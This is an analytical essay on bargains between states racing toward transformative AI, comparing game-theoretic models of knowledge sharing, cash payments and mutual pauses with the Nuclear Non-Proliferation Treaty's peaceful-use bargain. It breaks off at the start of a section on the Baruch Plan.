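In the main numerical example, a payoff next period is worth 95% of the same payoff now. Research produces a discovery 40% of the time, and one in ten discoveries at the frontier completes transformative AI. The winner then gains 1 in every period and the loser loses 4. Each discovery yields a benefit of 0.9 per period, and each state's research causes expected accident damage of 0.25 per period to both sides.

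With these numbers, the deal holds only if the gap is exactly 2. If the gap is 1, the laggard prefers to race, and if it is 3 or more, the leader does. Stafford and Trager plot these incentives as curves. The payoffs below are calculated from their rules, in units of one period's research cost. They exclude income from knowledge each state already has, and the leader's figures are for just after it makes a discovery.

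| Gap | Leader shares an old discovery | Leader keeps everything and races | Laggard accepts the deal | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.8 | 23.7 | −2.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 26.8 | 26.0 | −2.4 | −4.7 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 27.3 | −2.4 | −8.2 |

A leader that shares a discovery gives up half of the benefit, or 0.45 per period, which has a present value of 8.55. It accepts this to avoid a race that it might lose. As the gap grows, the leader becomes less likely to lose, and at a gap of 3 sharing is no longer worthwhile. The laggard, by contrast, becomes more willing to accept the deal as it falls further behind. It refuses when it is one step behind because it has a good enough chance of winning, but at two steps behind it expects to lose a race and would rather have the knowledge.

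The leader's margin at a gap of 2 is only 0.8, so the deal is fragile even here. The pattern can also change with the value of ordinary discoveries. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without getting anything in return. If they are worth somewhat more, it keeps racing, but the leader may still share with it to avoid the accidents it would cause. In the worked case they are worth even more, and a deal requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. If they are worth too much, no gap supports a deal.

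### Why cash can unravel

Suppose A pays B in money instead. B learns nothing, so the gap widens with each of A's discoveries. Suppose also that both know B would give up racing once it was five discoveries behind. A would then stop paying, because B would stay out of the race anyway. At a gap of four, B knows that A's next discovery will end the payments, so it does better to race while it still has a chance. A foresees this and has no reason to pay at a gap of four. The same reasoning applies at gaps of three, two and one, so the deal never starts.

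B could take a single large payment and race anyway. Access to A's models over the internet would probably work much like cash, since B could use a model without learning how to build one.

The sooner the last payment would come, the worse a cash deal unravels. If A has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, the next discovery takes 2.5 periods on average. If the chance is 2%, it takes 50, and B may be content with payments for that long. Stafford and Trager find that sharing knowledge works and cash fails when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still a long way off.

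They also find cases where both cash and shared knowledge work, and cases where only cash does. When the gap is 3, the worked case seems to be one where only cash works. Discoveries are so valuable in it that B would keep researching however far behind it fell, and A would always gain from stopping it. Under the model's rules, B's restraint at that gap raises A's payoff by about 45 and lowers B's by about 29, so a payment between those amounts would leave both better off, although A refuses to share knowledge. Cash has the further advantage that, as the gap grows, B becomes less likely to rejoin the race if something unexpected happens.

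So the choice between money and knowledge depends on what B would do if it fell far behind. If B would give up, A will eventually stop paying, so knowledge is safer. If B would keep going, money may be better.

### What each side can hide

So far, both states could see everything. Stafford and Trager also study a version in which B can do research in secret. B can't profit from its secret discoveries until it reveals them, and an accident would expose the research. If the research goes badly, B still receives A's discoveries and falls no further behind.

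For some parameter values, cheating is so tempting for B that A expects it and never agrees to share. For others, such as when transformative AI is many periods away or accidents are frequent or severe, B complies even though A cannot inspect it at all. In those cases, cheating would mean paying for research and risking exposure for a small chance of winning, when B could get most of the knowledge for free by complying.

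In another version, A can hide its discoveries. B can't insist on one old discovery for every new one, so they agree that A will share on a schedule, such as one discovery every three periods. This can also work, but A may be unlucky even if it is honest. If A has a 40% chance of making a discovery each period, it has a 22% chance of making none in three periods. It must still share an old one, which shrinks the gap. If the gap closes completely, A has nothing left to share, and the deal collapses because B can't tell bad luck from cheating.

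These results are more encouraging than one might expect, but in each version only one side lacks information about the other. In a real agreement, both A and B would have something to hide. Stafford and Trager also expect that states would need some ability to detect large-scale cheating.

### If the leader has to stop too

The bargain restrains only the laggard. The leader continues until it has transformative AI, and the only danger from that final step in the model is the loser's cost. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that, for the most dangerous technologies, a complete ban on some research may be better for humanity.

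If a treaty made A stop as well, A would have no new discoveries to share. With a gap of 2, it could share two old ones, which would end its lead. B couldn't compensate A with knowledge either, because in this model B knows nothing that A doesn't. A would want money or some other concession for stopping.

In the worked case, B would not pay enough to get A to stop. If both stop, neither gains or loses anything more. At a gap of 2, a race is worth 24.9 to A and −4.7 to B, so A would ask for at least 24.9 and B would offer at most 4.7. B's highest offer would meet A's lowest demand, at about 14.8, only if the expected accident damage from each state's research rose from 0.25 to about 0.71 per period. The same condition applied in the model based on Aarne and Petrie's work, where a paid halt was possible only if the two states together lost more from racing than they gained.

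In a mutual halt, each side can threaten to resume racing. Fudenberg and Koh show how two firms that start out even could use this threat to keep each other on a slower path without payments. Both keep pace with safety research, and if either speeds up, both race forever. This works if each firm prefers the slower path to a race at every later stage, and if the risk is low enough that racing is still a firm's best response when its rival races.

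That second condition matters because the danger that makes a halt attractive can also make the threat to restart unconvincing. In Gan's model of a mutual pause, a state that catches its rival cheating can either restart its own programme or keep waiting. In one scenario, a race that began at the start of the pause would have an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather wait than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower from cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers the risk, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months.

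A halt can sometimes hold without the threat of restarting. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never start again, so it has no way to threaten its rival. But when the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop as long as the other does, and a firm that sees its rival stop will stop too.

### When AI takes over the research

At the trigger, A's research speeds up before B's does. If the two have no sharing arrangement by then, the gap may soon be too large for them to agree on one. In the opening example, six months at triple speed tripled A's lead. The same growth would turn a gap of 2 into 6, and the leader in the worked case stops sharing at 3.

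An existing bargain has a different problem. A still hands over one old discovery for each new one, so the gap stays at 2, but B's threat to race is weaker because its researchers are now much slower than A's. Suppose automation doubles A's chance of a discovery to 80% per period while B's stays at 40%. A then has more discoveries to hand over. After a discovery, sharing is worth about 50 to A, while keeping everything and racing is worth about 77.

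B, on the other hand, now needs the deal badly, since it can expect −1.4 if the bargain continues and −32.9 if it has to race. It could therefore save the bargain by paying for the discoveries it used to get free. Each discovery is worth 8.55 to B, and with these numbers a price between about 4.2 and 5.5 for each leaves both states better off than a race. Because of the speed-up, A now sells knowledge instead of paying for restraint, and B has to find the money while also holding back.

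The bargain would also soon oblige A to share its method for automating research. With a gap of 2, B receives it once A has made two more discoveries. That would restore B's ability to race, which deters A from breaking the deal. It would also let B run a large secret research programme with few people, just when cheating had become most rewarding. A might well refuse to hand over that one discovery, and B would then have to treat the deal as over.

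Sharing cash instead of knowledge wouldn't necessarily help. Faster discoveries bring the last payment closer, so if the laggard, B, would eventually give up racing, a cash agreement also unravels more easily.

### Does a smaller prize make restraint easier?

Promising the loser a share could also weaken the reason to race, as it did in RAND's prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, where W is the winner's advantage. The winner takes everything if W is 1, and both sides do equally well if W is 0. Racing improves a state's odds of winning, but if a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe in which both sides lose C.

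A pause is stable if neither state would gain by racing while the other pauses. The laggard is usually harder to satisfy. Suppose the leader would win 70% of the time if both paused, with the lower level of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues use. If the winner gets everything (W = 1), their formulas give a stable pause only when a government considers catastrophe at least 2.6 times as bad as victory is good (C ≥ 2.6). If the winner gets 0.7 and the loser gets 0.3 (W = 0.7), a C of 1.5 is enough.

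That 0.3 could come from medicines or technology that spread to the loser anyway, or from a guaranteed share paid by the winner. The guaranteed share would have a stronger effect because it also makes winning less valuable. If the winner keeps 0.7 and pays the loser 0.3, the threshold falls to 0.75.

Two other models have similar implications. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

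However, when both states "pause" in the model by Roussel and colleagues, one of them still wins, only more safely, and so has something to share. This differs from the halt in a triggered agreement. The model also has only one round, so it leaves out whether the winner would keep its promise to share.

A widening lead makes this pause harder to keep. If the leader's chance of winning rises from 70% to 90% and W is 1, the laggard will pause only if C is at least 3.7, because it has little to lose by gambling. But in the knowledge bargain, a wider gap makes the laggard more willing to cooperate, because it is compensated for staying out.

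### Why lower stakes can also destroy a deal

Stafford and Trager get the opposite result when they reduce the cost of losing in their worked case from 4 to 1. The laggard would now accept the deal at any gap, since losing would do it little harm. But the leader refuses at every gap because it no longer fears a race enough to give away its discoveries. Under the model's rules, a gap of 2 supports a deal only when the cost of losing is between about 3.0 and 5.8, and a gap of 3 only when it is between about 5.1 and 12.4. Below about 1.8, no gap supports a deal.

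The results differ because the leader must do different things in the two models. Stafford and Trager's leader has to keep giving up something valuable, mainly because it fears losing a race, and it stops if that fear goes. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states hand over nothing to cooperate. They only have to refrain from racing, and a smaller prize makes racing less tempting. Their model also has a single round, so states can't use a future race as punishment, and making a race less frightening cannot weaken the enforcement of their pause.

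The laggard can also do better when a deal fails at low stakes than when one holds at high stakes. At a gap of 2, it expects 17.6 from racing when the penalty for losing is 1, but −2.4 from the deal when the penalty is 4. The leader does worse without the deal, and both states' research now causes accidents. Countries outside the race bear some of that risk and receive none of the discoveries, so the lower stakes may leave them worse off.

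Both effects appear in Gan's model of a mutual pause, where each state values survival at 1 and full strategic control at a further 4. According to the payoff formulas, if the value of control falls below 2.67, a state that catches its rival cheating would rather wait than restart, so the threat that sustained the pause disappears. Below 2, neither state wants to cheat, so the agreement is unnecessary. But a smaller reduction, to between 2 and 2.67, can ruin the agreement, because a state would still gain from cheating and its rival would not punish it.

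This makes a guaranteed share harder to design, because governments are more likely to agree to a small share than a large one, and a small share may remove the threat but leave the temptation.

It also matters whether B gets its share even after a race or only if it holds back. Suppose the winner in Stafford and Trager's worked case must always pay the loser, even if both raced. At a gap of 2, the leader stops sharing knowledge once this payment exceeds about 0.55 per period, because losing a race is no longer bad enough. If B gets the share only after complying, A fears a race as much as before but pays more if it cooperates than if it races, so it would accept a share of at most about 0.10.

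Outside money could help fund a conditional share. At a gap of 1, B normally refuses the deal, but it would accept if promised 0.47 per period after A's victory. A would pay at most 0.38, so other countries would have to add about 0.09. These figures assume that A still pays after it has won.

### A test with rival AI companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies companies instead of states, and its results favour a smaller commercial prize. Three AI companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving first improves a company's chance of winning the prize, but faster research makes a catastrophe for all of them more likely.

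In the main scenario, the prize makes up half of what the companies stand to gain. Each devotes 50% of its computing power to this research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If the prize is a quarter of the total, they devote about 8%, take about 29 months instead of 18 to reach the final milestone, and face a 49% chance of catastrophe. If it is three quarters, they devote as much as the model allows, and the chance rises to 81%. Because Gan chose the strength of the competition so that companies would devote 50% in the main scenario, the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

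A smaller prize helps here for much the same reason as in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Each company chooses its research spending once and keeps to it, so no company rewards another for holding back or punishes it for speeding up. Gan's result therefore supports the claim that a smaller prize weakens the urge to race, but it can't show whether a smaller prize would also undermine a bargain that depends on fear of a race.

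Even if arriving first brought no advantage, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 12%, compared with 6% under a common limit on research. Companies would still go too fast because each counts only part of the danger it creates. This matters more when the danger is lower. If a full-speed race carries a 25% risk, removing the advantage closes 69% of the difference between racing and a common limit, compared with 91% in the main scenario. A voluntary promise to follow the limit wouldn't hold, since each company would gain by speeding up again.

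Sharing knowledge can also remove the contest, but only if every company publishes all its discoveries immediately. None can then get ahead, and each bears the full danger that its research adds, so they slow to the same pace as under a common limit. If companies publish late, part of the contest returns. With Gan's numbers, a six-month head start multiplies a company's odds against each rival by about 1.6. Stafford and Trager's bargain depends on such a delay, because the leader agrees to share only if it can stay ahead and win.

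## The peaceful-use bargain of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

States have traded technology for restraint on a large scale since 1970, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them, and the treaty gives them a right to civil nuclear technology. It has 191 parties, nearly every country in the world, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The exchange resembles the one in Stafford and Trager's model. Much of what a country learns from running reactors can help it build bombs, and sharing AI would have a similar drawback.

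### What each article trades

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), divides its members into two groups. The nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

| Article | Obligation | Who carries the burden |
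|---|---|---|
| I | Give nobody nuclear weapons, and help no state without them to make them | Weapon states |
| II | Do not make, acquire or accept nuclear weapons | States without weapons |
| III | Accept inspection of all nuclear material in peaceful use, and export such material only under inspection | States without weapons for the inspections, all members for the exports |
| IV | Help with the exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses, to which every member has a right | All members, in practice those with the technology |
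| V | Make the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions available at low cost | All members, in practice the weapon states |
| VI | Negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | All members |

The treaty defines the restraint it requires much more exactly than the benefits it offers in return. A state that joined at the start had 180 days to begin negotiating an inspection agreement, which had to take effect within another eighteen months. Article IV, by contrast, specifies no quantities. Article VI calls for an end to the arms race "at an early date" but sets no date. It requires only negotiations, so a weapon state can argue that it has complied without dismantling any warheads.

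Article V promised a benefit that turned out to be worthless. In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to dig canals and release natural gas with nuclear explosions. States without nuclear weapons had to give up making such devices, because a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city. In return, Article V offered them the benefits of peaceful explosions at a price that excluded research and development costs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the treaty's inspections, wrote guidelines for observing the explosions and includes them in its collection of treaty documents.

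No country ever received a peaceful nuclear explosion under the treaty. The United States gave up its programme in the 1970s, after the tests had shown little commercial potential and the public had turned against the fallout. The Soviet Union stopped in 1988, and the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests makes no exception for peaceful ones. The promise failed without anyone cheating, and the states that had accepted it could not claim anything else instead. A lagging state that accepts a share of future gains from AI takes a similar risk, so it would do well to ask for a guaranteed minimum.

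Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The article doesn't oblige a departing state to return anything it has received. It also once gave states without nuclear weapons some leverage, because it called for a conference after 25 years at which a majority would extend the treaty either indefinitely or for fixed periods. The majority could have chosen short periods and demanded progress on disarmament before each renewal. These states lost that leverage in May 1995, when the conference extended the treaty indefinitely.

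### How the sharing articles entered the text

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted a treaty because they feared that many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. President John F. Kennedy warned of this in 1963, and China tested its first bomb the following year. American intelligence thought that as many as 15 countries had incentives to build nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008).

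The United States presented its first draft of the treaty on 17 August 1965 and the Soviet Union presented its own on 24 September, according to Mohamed Shaker's history of the negotiations. Their talks dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons, and much of the argument was about whether the United States could share control of nuclear weapons with its European allies. By the end of 1966 the two governments had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons to any state that didn't already have them.

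States without nuclear weapons objected that the treaty would divide the world permanently into haves and have-nots. *The IAEA Solution* notes that some of them were countries that American intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building a bomb within a decade. These states, whose signatures the superpowers needed most, insisted on guaranteed access to peaceful nuclear technology. Washington and Moscow began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved the final version in June 1968.

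The objectors had more influence than their military strength would suggest, because the treaty needed wide support to be legitimate. *Into the bargain*, a dissertation on the diplomacy of the period, adds that Latin American countries were negotiating their own nuclear-free zone at the same time, which also helped the have-nots get their preferences into the text.

According to the New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT*, several governments proposed specific duties to hand over information and materials, but these proposals failed, and Article IV left unclear what states with the technology had to do. This suited those states, since they could decide for themselves how much to share.

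### Whether the offer bought restraint

Dane Swango, a political scientist, argued in 2014 that civil nuclear assistance was not a real inducement to join the treaty. Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015) discuss his case in *H-Diplo/ISSF Forum, No. 8*, a set of reviews of new research on the treaty's origins. The United States was already helping other countries with nuclear energy, and Article IV mostly continued that policy. The United States could also keep helping countries that stayed outside the treaty, so a government might gain little by signing. The offer appealed mainly to countries without nuclear technology, and Washington wasn't worried about those countries. Countries that could have built a bomb on their own already had the technology, and some of them wanted to sell it.

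Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was essential for getting the treaty accepted, whatever Washington intended. They quote Swango as writing that non-aligned states and the superpowers' allies said they could not join a discriminatory system without getting something in return. Jane Vaynman, a reviewer in the H-Diplo forum, also reads Swango as accepting that the concession helped make the treaty viable, although few people expected the weapon states to honour it. Both sides therefore seem to agree that Article IV helped produce a text that many governments could sign, but they disagree about whether it changed what any particular government did afterwards.

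The best evidence that nuclear assistance induced states to join non-proliferation agreements comes from the period after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Most major suppliers then began to require membership of such agreements before they would provide assistance. In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons (2019) examined how governments decided whether to join and found that this requirement persuaded states to do so, especially in the case of the NPT.

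Swango and Gibbons can therefore both be largely right. In 1968 a country could expect much the same peaceful nuclear help whether or not it signed the treaty, so the help was hardly a side payment. It became one when suppliers started refusing to help non-members.

Joining the treaty is also different from forgoing nuclear weapons, and governments had reasons besides peaceful-use benefits to do either. Gavin and colleagues emphasise that the superpowers threatened sanctions and extended their nuclear protection to allies. For a country like West Germany, with Soviet forces across the border, American protection probably mattered more than access to reactors.

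Stafford and Trager also see the treaty as an example of their Goldilocks effect, in which a bargain needs a gap between leader and laggards that is neither too small nor too large. The weapon states made concessions because several countries were close to a bomb, and most other countries accepted because they were not too close to one. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built weapons. The gap may have been too small for them to accept the bargain, but each also had a dangerous neighbour, which would explain their decision not to join just as well.

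### Whether civil help spreads weapons

The main objection to rewarding restraint with dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, is that the technology may help produce the weapons the reward was supposed to prevent. This worry goes back to Atoms for Peace, which President Dwight Eisenhower announced at the United Nations in December 1953. The United States trained foreign scientists and supplied research reactors in return for promises of peaceful use, but it did not require recipients to renounce nuclear weapons altogether.

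The risk of this approach is that a state can use peaceful nuclear aid to make explosives, as India did. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s and the United States provided heavy water to run it, both on the understanding that India would use the reactor peacefully. India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear explosion, which it described as peaceful.

Several political scientists have tested whether India was typical. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) statistically analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat.

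*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) examined a narrower category, sensitive assistance, such as bomb designs and plants for producing bomb material. Of the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, three had received such help: Israel, China and Pakistan. In a statistical comparison that also covered other countries, recipients were more likely to acquire weapons.

Israel and Egypt are two of the cases behind Kroenig's figures. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and one small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium, and gave it a weapon design. By 1967 Israel had assembled a bomb. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and China for sensitive nuclear help from the 1960s onwards, but both refused, and Egypt never built a bomb.

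But these cases provide little evidence about ordinary civil sharing. The Soviet Union helped China partly because it wanted China to be better able to deter an American attack, whereas civil sharing is offered in exchange for restraint. Withholding sensitive assistance also doesn't reliably prevent proliferation, since six of the nine countries got their weapons without it.

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) reports a more reassuring result for nuclear power. Countries that were generating nuclear electricity, or building reactors to do so, were not significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Among countries that already had a weapons programme, those with nuclear power were not significantly more likely to succeed.

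Miller gives two explanations. A secret weapons programme is easier to discover beside a power programme, which buys equipment abroad and has visible sites under inspection. A country that depends on foreign suppliers for its electricity also loses more if they impose sanctions. Miller attributes much of this to deliberate steps by governments that feared the spread of reactors and wanted to control the danger.

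The studies measure different kinds of help, which makes their results easier to reconcile. Miller mentions another study, by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, which found that states were more likely to pursue weapons if they had received IAEA technical aid related to the fuel cycle. The fuel cycle includes enriching uranium and extracting plutonium from used fuel, the two steps that can also provide the explosive material for a bomb. A country can run a power station on imported fuel without learning to do either.

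#### Who asks for help, and who signs

All these comparisons have a selection problem. A government that secretly wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for civil nuclear help, so recipients could be more likely to start weapons programmes even if the help made no difference.

In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 20 want a bomb, and 40% of those 20 will start a weapons programme whether or not they receive civil nuclear help. If 15 of them receive help, along with 25 of the other 80, then 6 of the 40 recipients start a programme, compared with 2 of the 60 others. Recipients are 4.5 times as likely to start one, even though the help had no effect. Suppliers' choices can widen this gap, since Kroenig's earlier research found that suppliers prefer to give sensitive help to states that share an enemy with them, and such states have more reason than most to want a bomb.

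The same problem makes the treaty look better than it is. If 75 of the 80 uninterested countries join, and only 5 of the 20 that want a bomb, then 2.5% of members start a programme compared with 30% of non-members, even though membership again changed nobody's behaviour. So Stafford and Trager's citation of Fuhrmann's further finding, that NPT members are less likely to start a weapons programme, doesn't prove that the treaty restrains them. A later study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to correct for differences in how willing states were to join, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

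Statistical controls can reduce the selection problem but can't remove it, because no dataset records what a government secretly wants. Case histories provide further evidence. With French help, Israel's programme went from one small reactor to a bomb in under a decade, and it would very likely have taken longer without that help. The evidence as a whole suggests that it is dangerous to help a state make bomb material if it wants weapons, and that inspected power reactors add much less to the risk. The treaty itself probably does some good, though less than a simple comparison of members and non-members implies.

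### When suppliers attached conditions

Defenders of the bargain can reply that suppliers changed the terms after India's explosion. The United States led the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on common rules. Congress then passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which set much stricter requirements for nuclear cooperation with the United States, according to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks.

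Whether conditional help reduces the number of weapons programmes depends on how many of the countries that accept it would have joined the treaty anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that membership halves a country's chance of starting a programme and that civil help then raises a member's chance by half. The offer would cut the risk to 75% of its original level in a country that joined because of it, but raise the risk from 50% to 75% of that level in a country that would have joined anyway.

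If all the recipients began with the same risk of building a bomb, the offer reduces the total risk only if more than half of them joined the treaty because of it. If the countries it persuaded began with three times the risk of the others, more than a quarter is enough. The offer therefore needs to persuade countries that might build a bomb, but Swango thinks it appealed mostly to countries that were unlikely to.

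Conditions also work only if all the suppliers apply them. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil, which had not joined the NPT, power stations and plants for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. France and West Germany were both using sensitive technology to win export contracts. The United States pressed West Germany to cancel the deal. West Germany refused, but the deal slowed down and the two countries never fully carried it out. According to Gavin and colleagues, the hardest bargaining over the suppliers' rules was among the Western allies, while the Soviet Union supported the rules early on.

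Shared technology can also leak from a recipient that keeps its commitments. Around 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands began developing the gas centrifuge together, a machine that enriches uranium for reactors or bombs. The United States supported the project because it thought this would make West Germany more likely to sign the NPT. West Germany did sign and has never built a bomb. But A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan in the 1970s. Pakistan used the technology for its own weapons, and Kroenig records that it later passed sensitive technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

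The United States has since tried to share reactors without sharing the technology to make their fuel. Its agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan require them to forgo fuel-making. In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, Richard Cleary describes how Article IV complicates this effort. Many governments read its "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy as covering enrichment, so they see a request to give up enrichment as taking back something the treaty granted them. Article IV's vague promise helped the superpowers get signatures in 1968, but it later gave other governments grounds for claiming the technology that the superpowers most wanted to withhold.

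### What the treaty asked of its leaders

The weapon states gave up very little. They kept their arsenals and could enlarge them, and for about two decades after 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union did. Those two arsenals later shrank largely because the two countries negotiated directly with each other. START I, signed in 1991, allowed each side about 6,000 deployed warheads, and each cut its forces in return for the other's cuts. France and China stayed outside the NPT until 1992 and could still join as weapon states.

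The leading states gave up little by offering civil assistance, because they had reactors to sell and wanted customers. Their largest concession was probably President Lyndon Johnson's decision, under Soviet pressure, to abandon plans for a nuclear force that NATO members would have run jointly. *Into the bargain* attributes his decision partly to his hope that a treaty would quiet domestic opposition to the Vietnam War. He gave up only an option for sharing weapons with allies, and the United States kept all its warheads.

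The compliance condition was therefore easy for the leaders to meet. The treaty restrained their potential rivals and left their own weapons programmes alone, and in return they shared peaceful nuclear technology, which they were happy to do. In the earlier example's terms, state A gave several state Bs benefits for staying behind while it went on building. This is a precedent for a shared lead, but it is weak evidence that B could get A to stop by offering it benefits.

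Ukraine comes closer to a case of that kind. It inherited a large part of the Soviet nuclear arsenal in 1991 and agreed in 1994 to send the warheads to Russia. In return it received fuel for its power stations, American money for dismantling the arsenal, and written assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States that they would respect its borders. Stafford and Trager count civil nuclear assistance among the reasons for its decision. But Ukraine was poor and newly independent, and Moscow still controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine was giving up much less usable power than a leading AI state would. Russia also broke its assurance by invading Ukraine twice in the following decades, which would probably make a leading AI state more reluctant to trade military superiority for promises.

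### India's exception and North Korea's exit

A conditional benefit loses some of its force when a state that never met the condition receives it anyway. India refused to join the NPT as a state without weapons, so American law and the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group barred it from nuclear trade. After India tested weapons again in 1998, Washington imposed sanctions but also opened high-level negotiations, and the two governments announced a nuclear cooperation deal in July 2005 (Levine, 2015, *When Strategic Optimism and Nonproliferation Collide*). In September 2008 the Group made an exception for India.

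India accepted inspection of its civil reactors and repeated its promise not to test, but kept its weapons and the facilities that supply them. It now had the same access to nuclear trade that other countries had given up the bomb to get. India had gone without most of that trade for more than thirty years, a substantial penalty, and few countries are important enough to expect the same treatment. But the exception suggests that a large market and a useful strategic position can eventually matter more than compliance. A large country that is behind in AI might draw the same conclusion and wait for a similar exception.

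North Korea did join the treaty, in 1985, after the Soviet Union made membership a condition for supplying power reactors, but the reactors never arrived. It announced its withdrawal in 1993, then suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003, after the collapse of a 1994 deal described in a later section, it announced that the withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served almost all of the notice period. It tested a bomb in 2006. The Soviet offer had persuaded North Korea to sign, but a signature is easier to obtain than lasting restraint, and by 2003 the country had no civil nuclear trade worth losing.

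### The 2026 Review Conference

Members meet roughly every five years to review how the treaty is working. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row without an agreed outcome. The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran. Diplomats told Arms Control Today anonymously that the American delegation insisted on language faulting Iran (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran refused it and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities that were under inspection.

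In the dispute, each side accused the other of failing to keep its part of the bargain. The United States said Iran was enriching uranium to levels that have no civilian purpose, which would be an abuse of its right to peaceful technology. Iran replied that two countries with nuclear weapons had attacked it, and that the weapon states were violating the treaty by refusing to disarm.

Disarmament would have been a problem even without Iran. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four versions of the outcome document. The United Nations reported that by the last one, the passages on the urgency of disarmament, the expansion of arsenals and a successor to New START had been cut or weakened. The drafters also removed the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation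 Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), from the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, blamed the intransigence of the five nuclear-weapon states. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also criticised their resistance to serious talks.

The treaty's legal obligations still apply, and its members will not hold their next review until 2031. Many states keep their side of the bargain even though they think the other side has broken its own. One likely reason is that their restraint protects them from each other. If Brazil resumed work towards a bomb to punish Washington for not disarming, Argentina would have more to fear than the United States. States without weapons therefore benefit from the treaty even when the nuclear powers give them nothing in return, which also makes their threats to leave less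 convincing. An AI agreement between two main rivals would not have many neighbouring states that stay in for protection from each other, so B would have little reason to stay if A stopped delivering.

### What carries over to AI

The nuclear bargain relies on a physical difference between reactor fuel and weapons material. Fuel for most power reactors contains up to about 5% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while weapons usually require about 90%. Inspectors can weigh the material, take samples and check whether any is missing. A general AI model has no comparable dividing line. A model that helps a hospital plan treatments can also help an army plan an attack, and after the trigger it can do AI research. A treaty that promised B the fullest possible exchange of "peaceful AI" would therefore also promise it most of the capabilities useful for war and AI research.

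The agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan suggest a better model, in which the leader shares the product but keeps the means of making it. For AI, B would receive medical discoveries or supervised use of A's models, and would give up large training runs of its own. But A can cut off access to a model at once, whereas a reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel already inside it, which gives its owner time to find another supplier. B would need an equivalent reserve, such as a copy of an older model that it could run without A's permission.

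Conditional supply would also need a suppliers' group. If A offered its models only to states that accepted limits on training, a competitor could offer similar models without the limits, as West Germany did with nuclear technology for Brazil. The main nuclear suppliers were outside the group of states they wanted to restrain, whereas the second most important AI supplier is likely to be B itself.

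Miller's finding about detection applies more easily to AI. A country that runs its hospitals and tax offices on A's models reveals much of what it is doing to A, and would suffer if A withdrew them. Smaller countries may accept that dependence, as many accept foreign reactors. B probably wouldn't, because it would let A observe B's government at work.

Theft would be more damaging than it was in the nuclear case. Khan brought stolen centrifuge designs home in the 1970s, but Pakistan still had to build the machines and make them work. Even with Chinese help, it did not assemble its first weapon until 1990, by Kroenig's account. Someone who copied a model's weights could run the model the same day, given enough chips.

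## The Baruch Plan: a benefit promised for later

In June 1946, two decades before the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals, the United States offered at the United Nations to give up its own. It was then the only country with atomic bombs. The Soviet Union, the laggard, would open its territory to inspectors and build no bombs. In return, the American monopoly would end and every country would share the benefits of atomic energy, but only after the controls were working.

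### An authority to own the dangerous work

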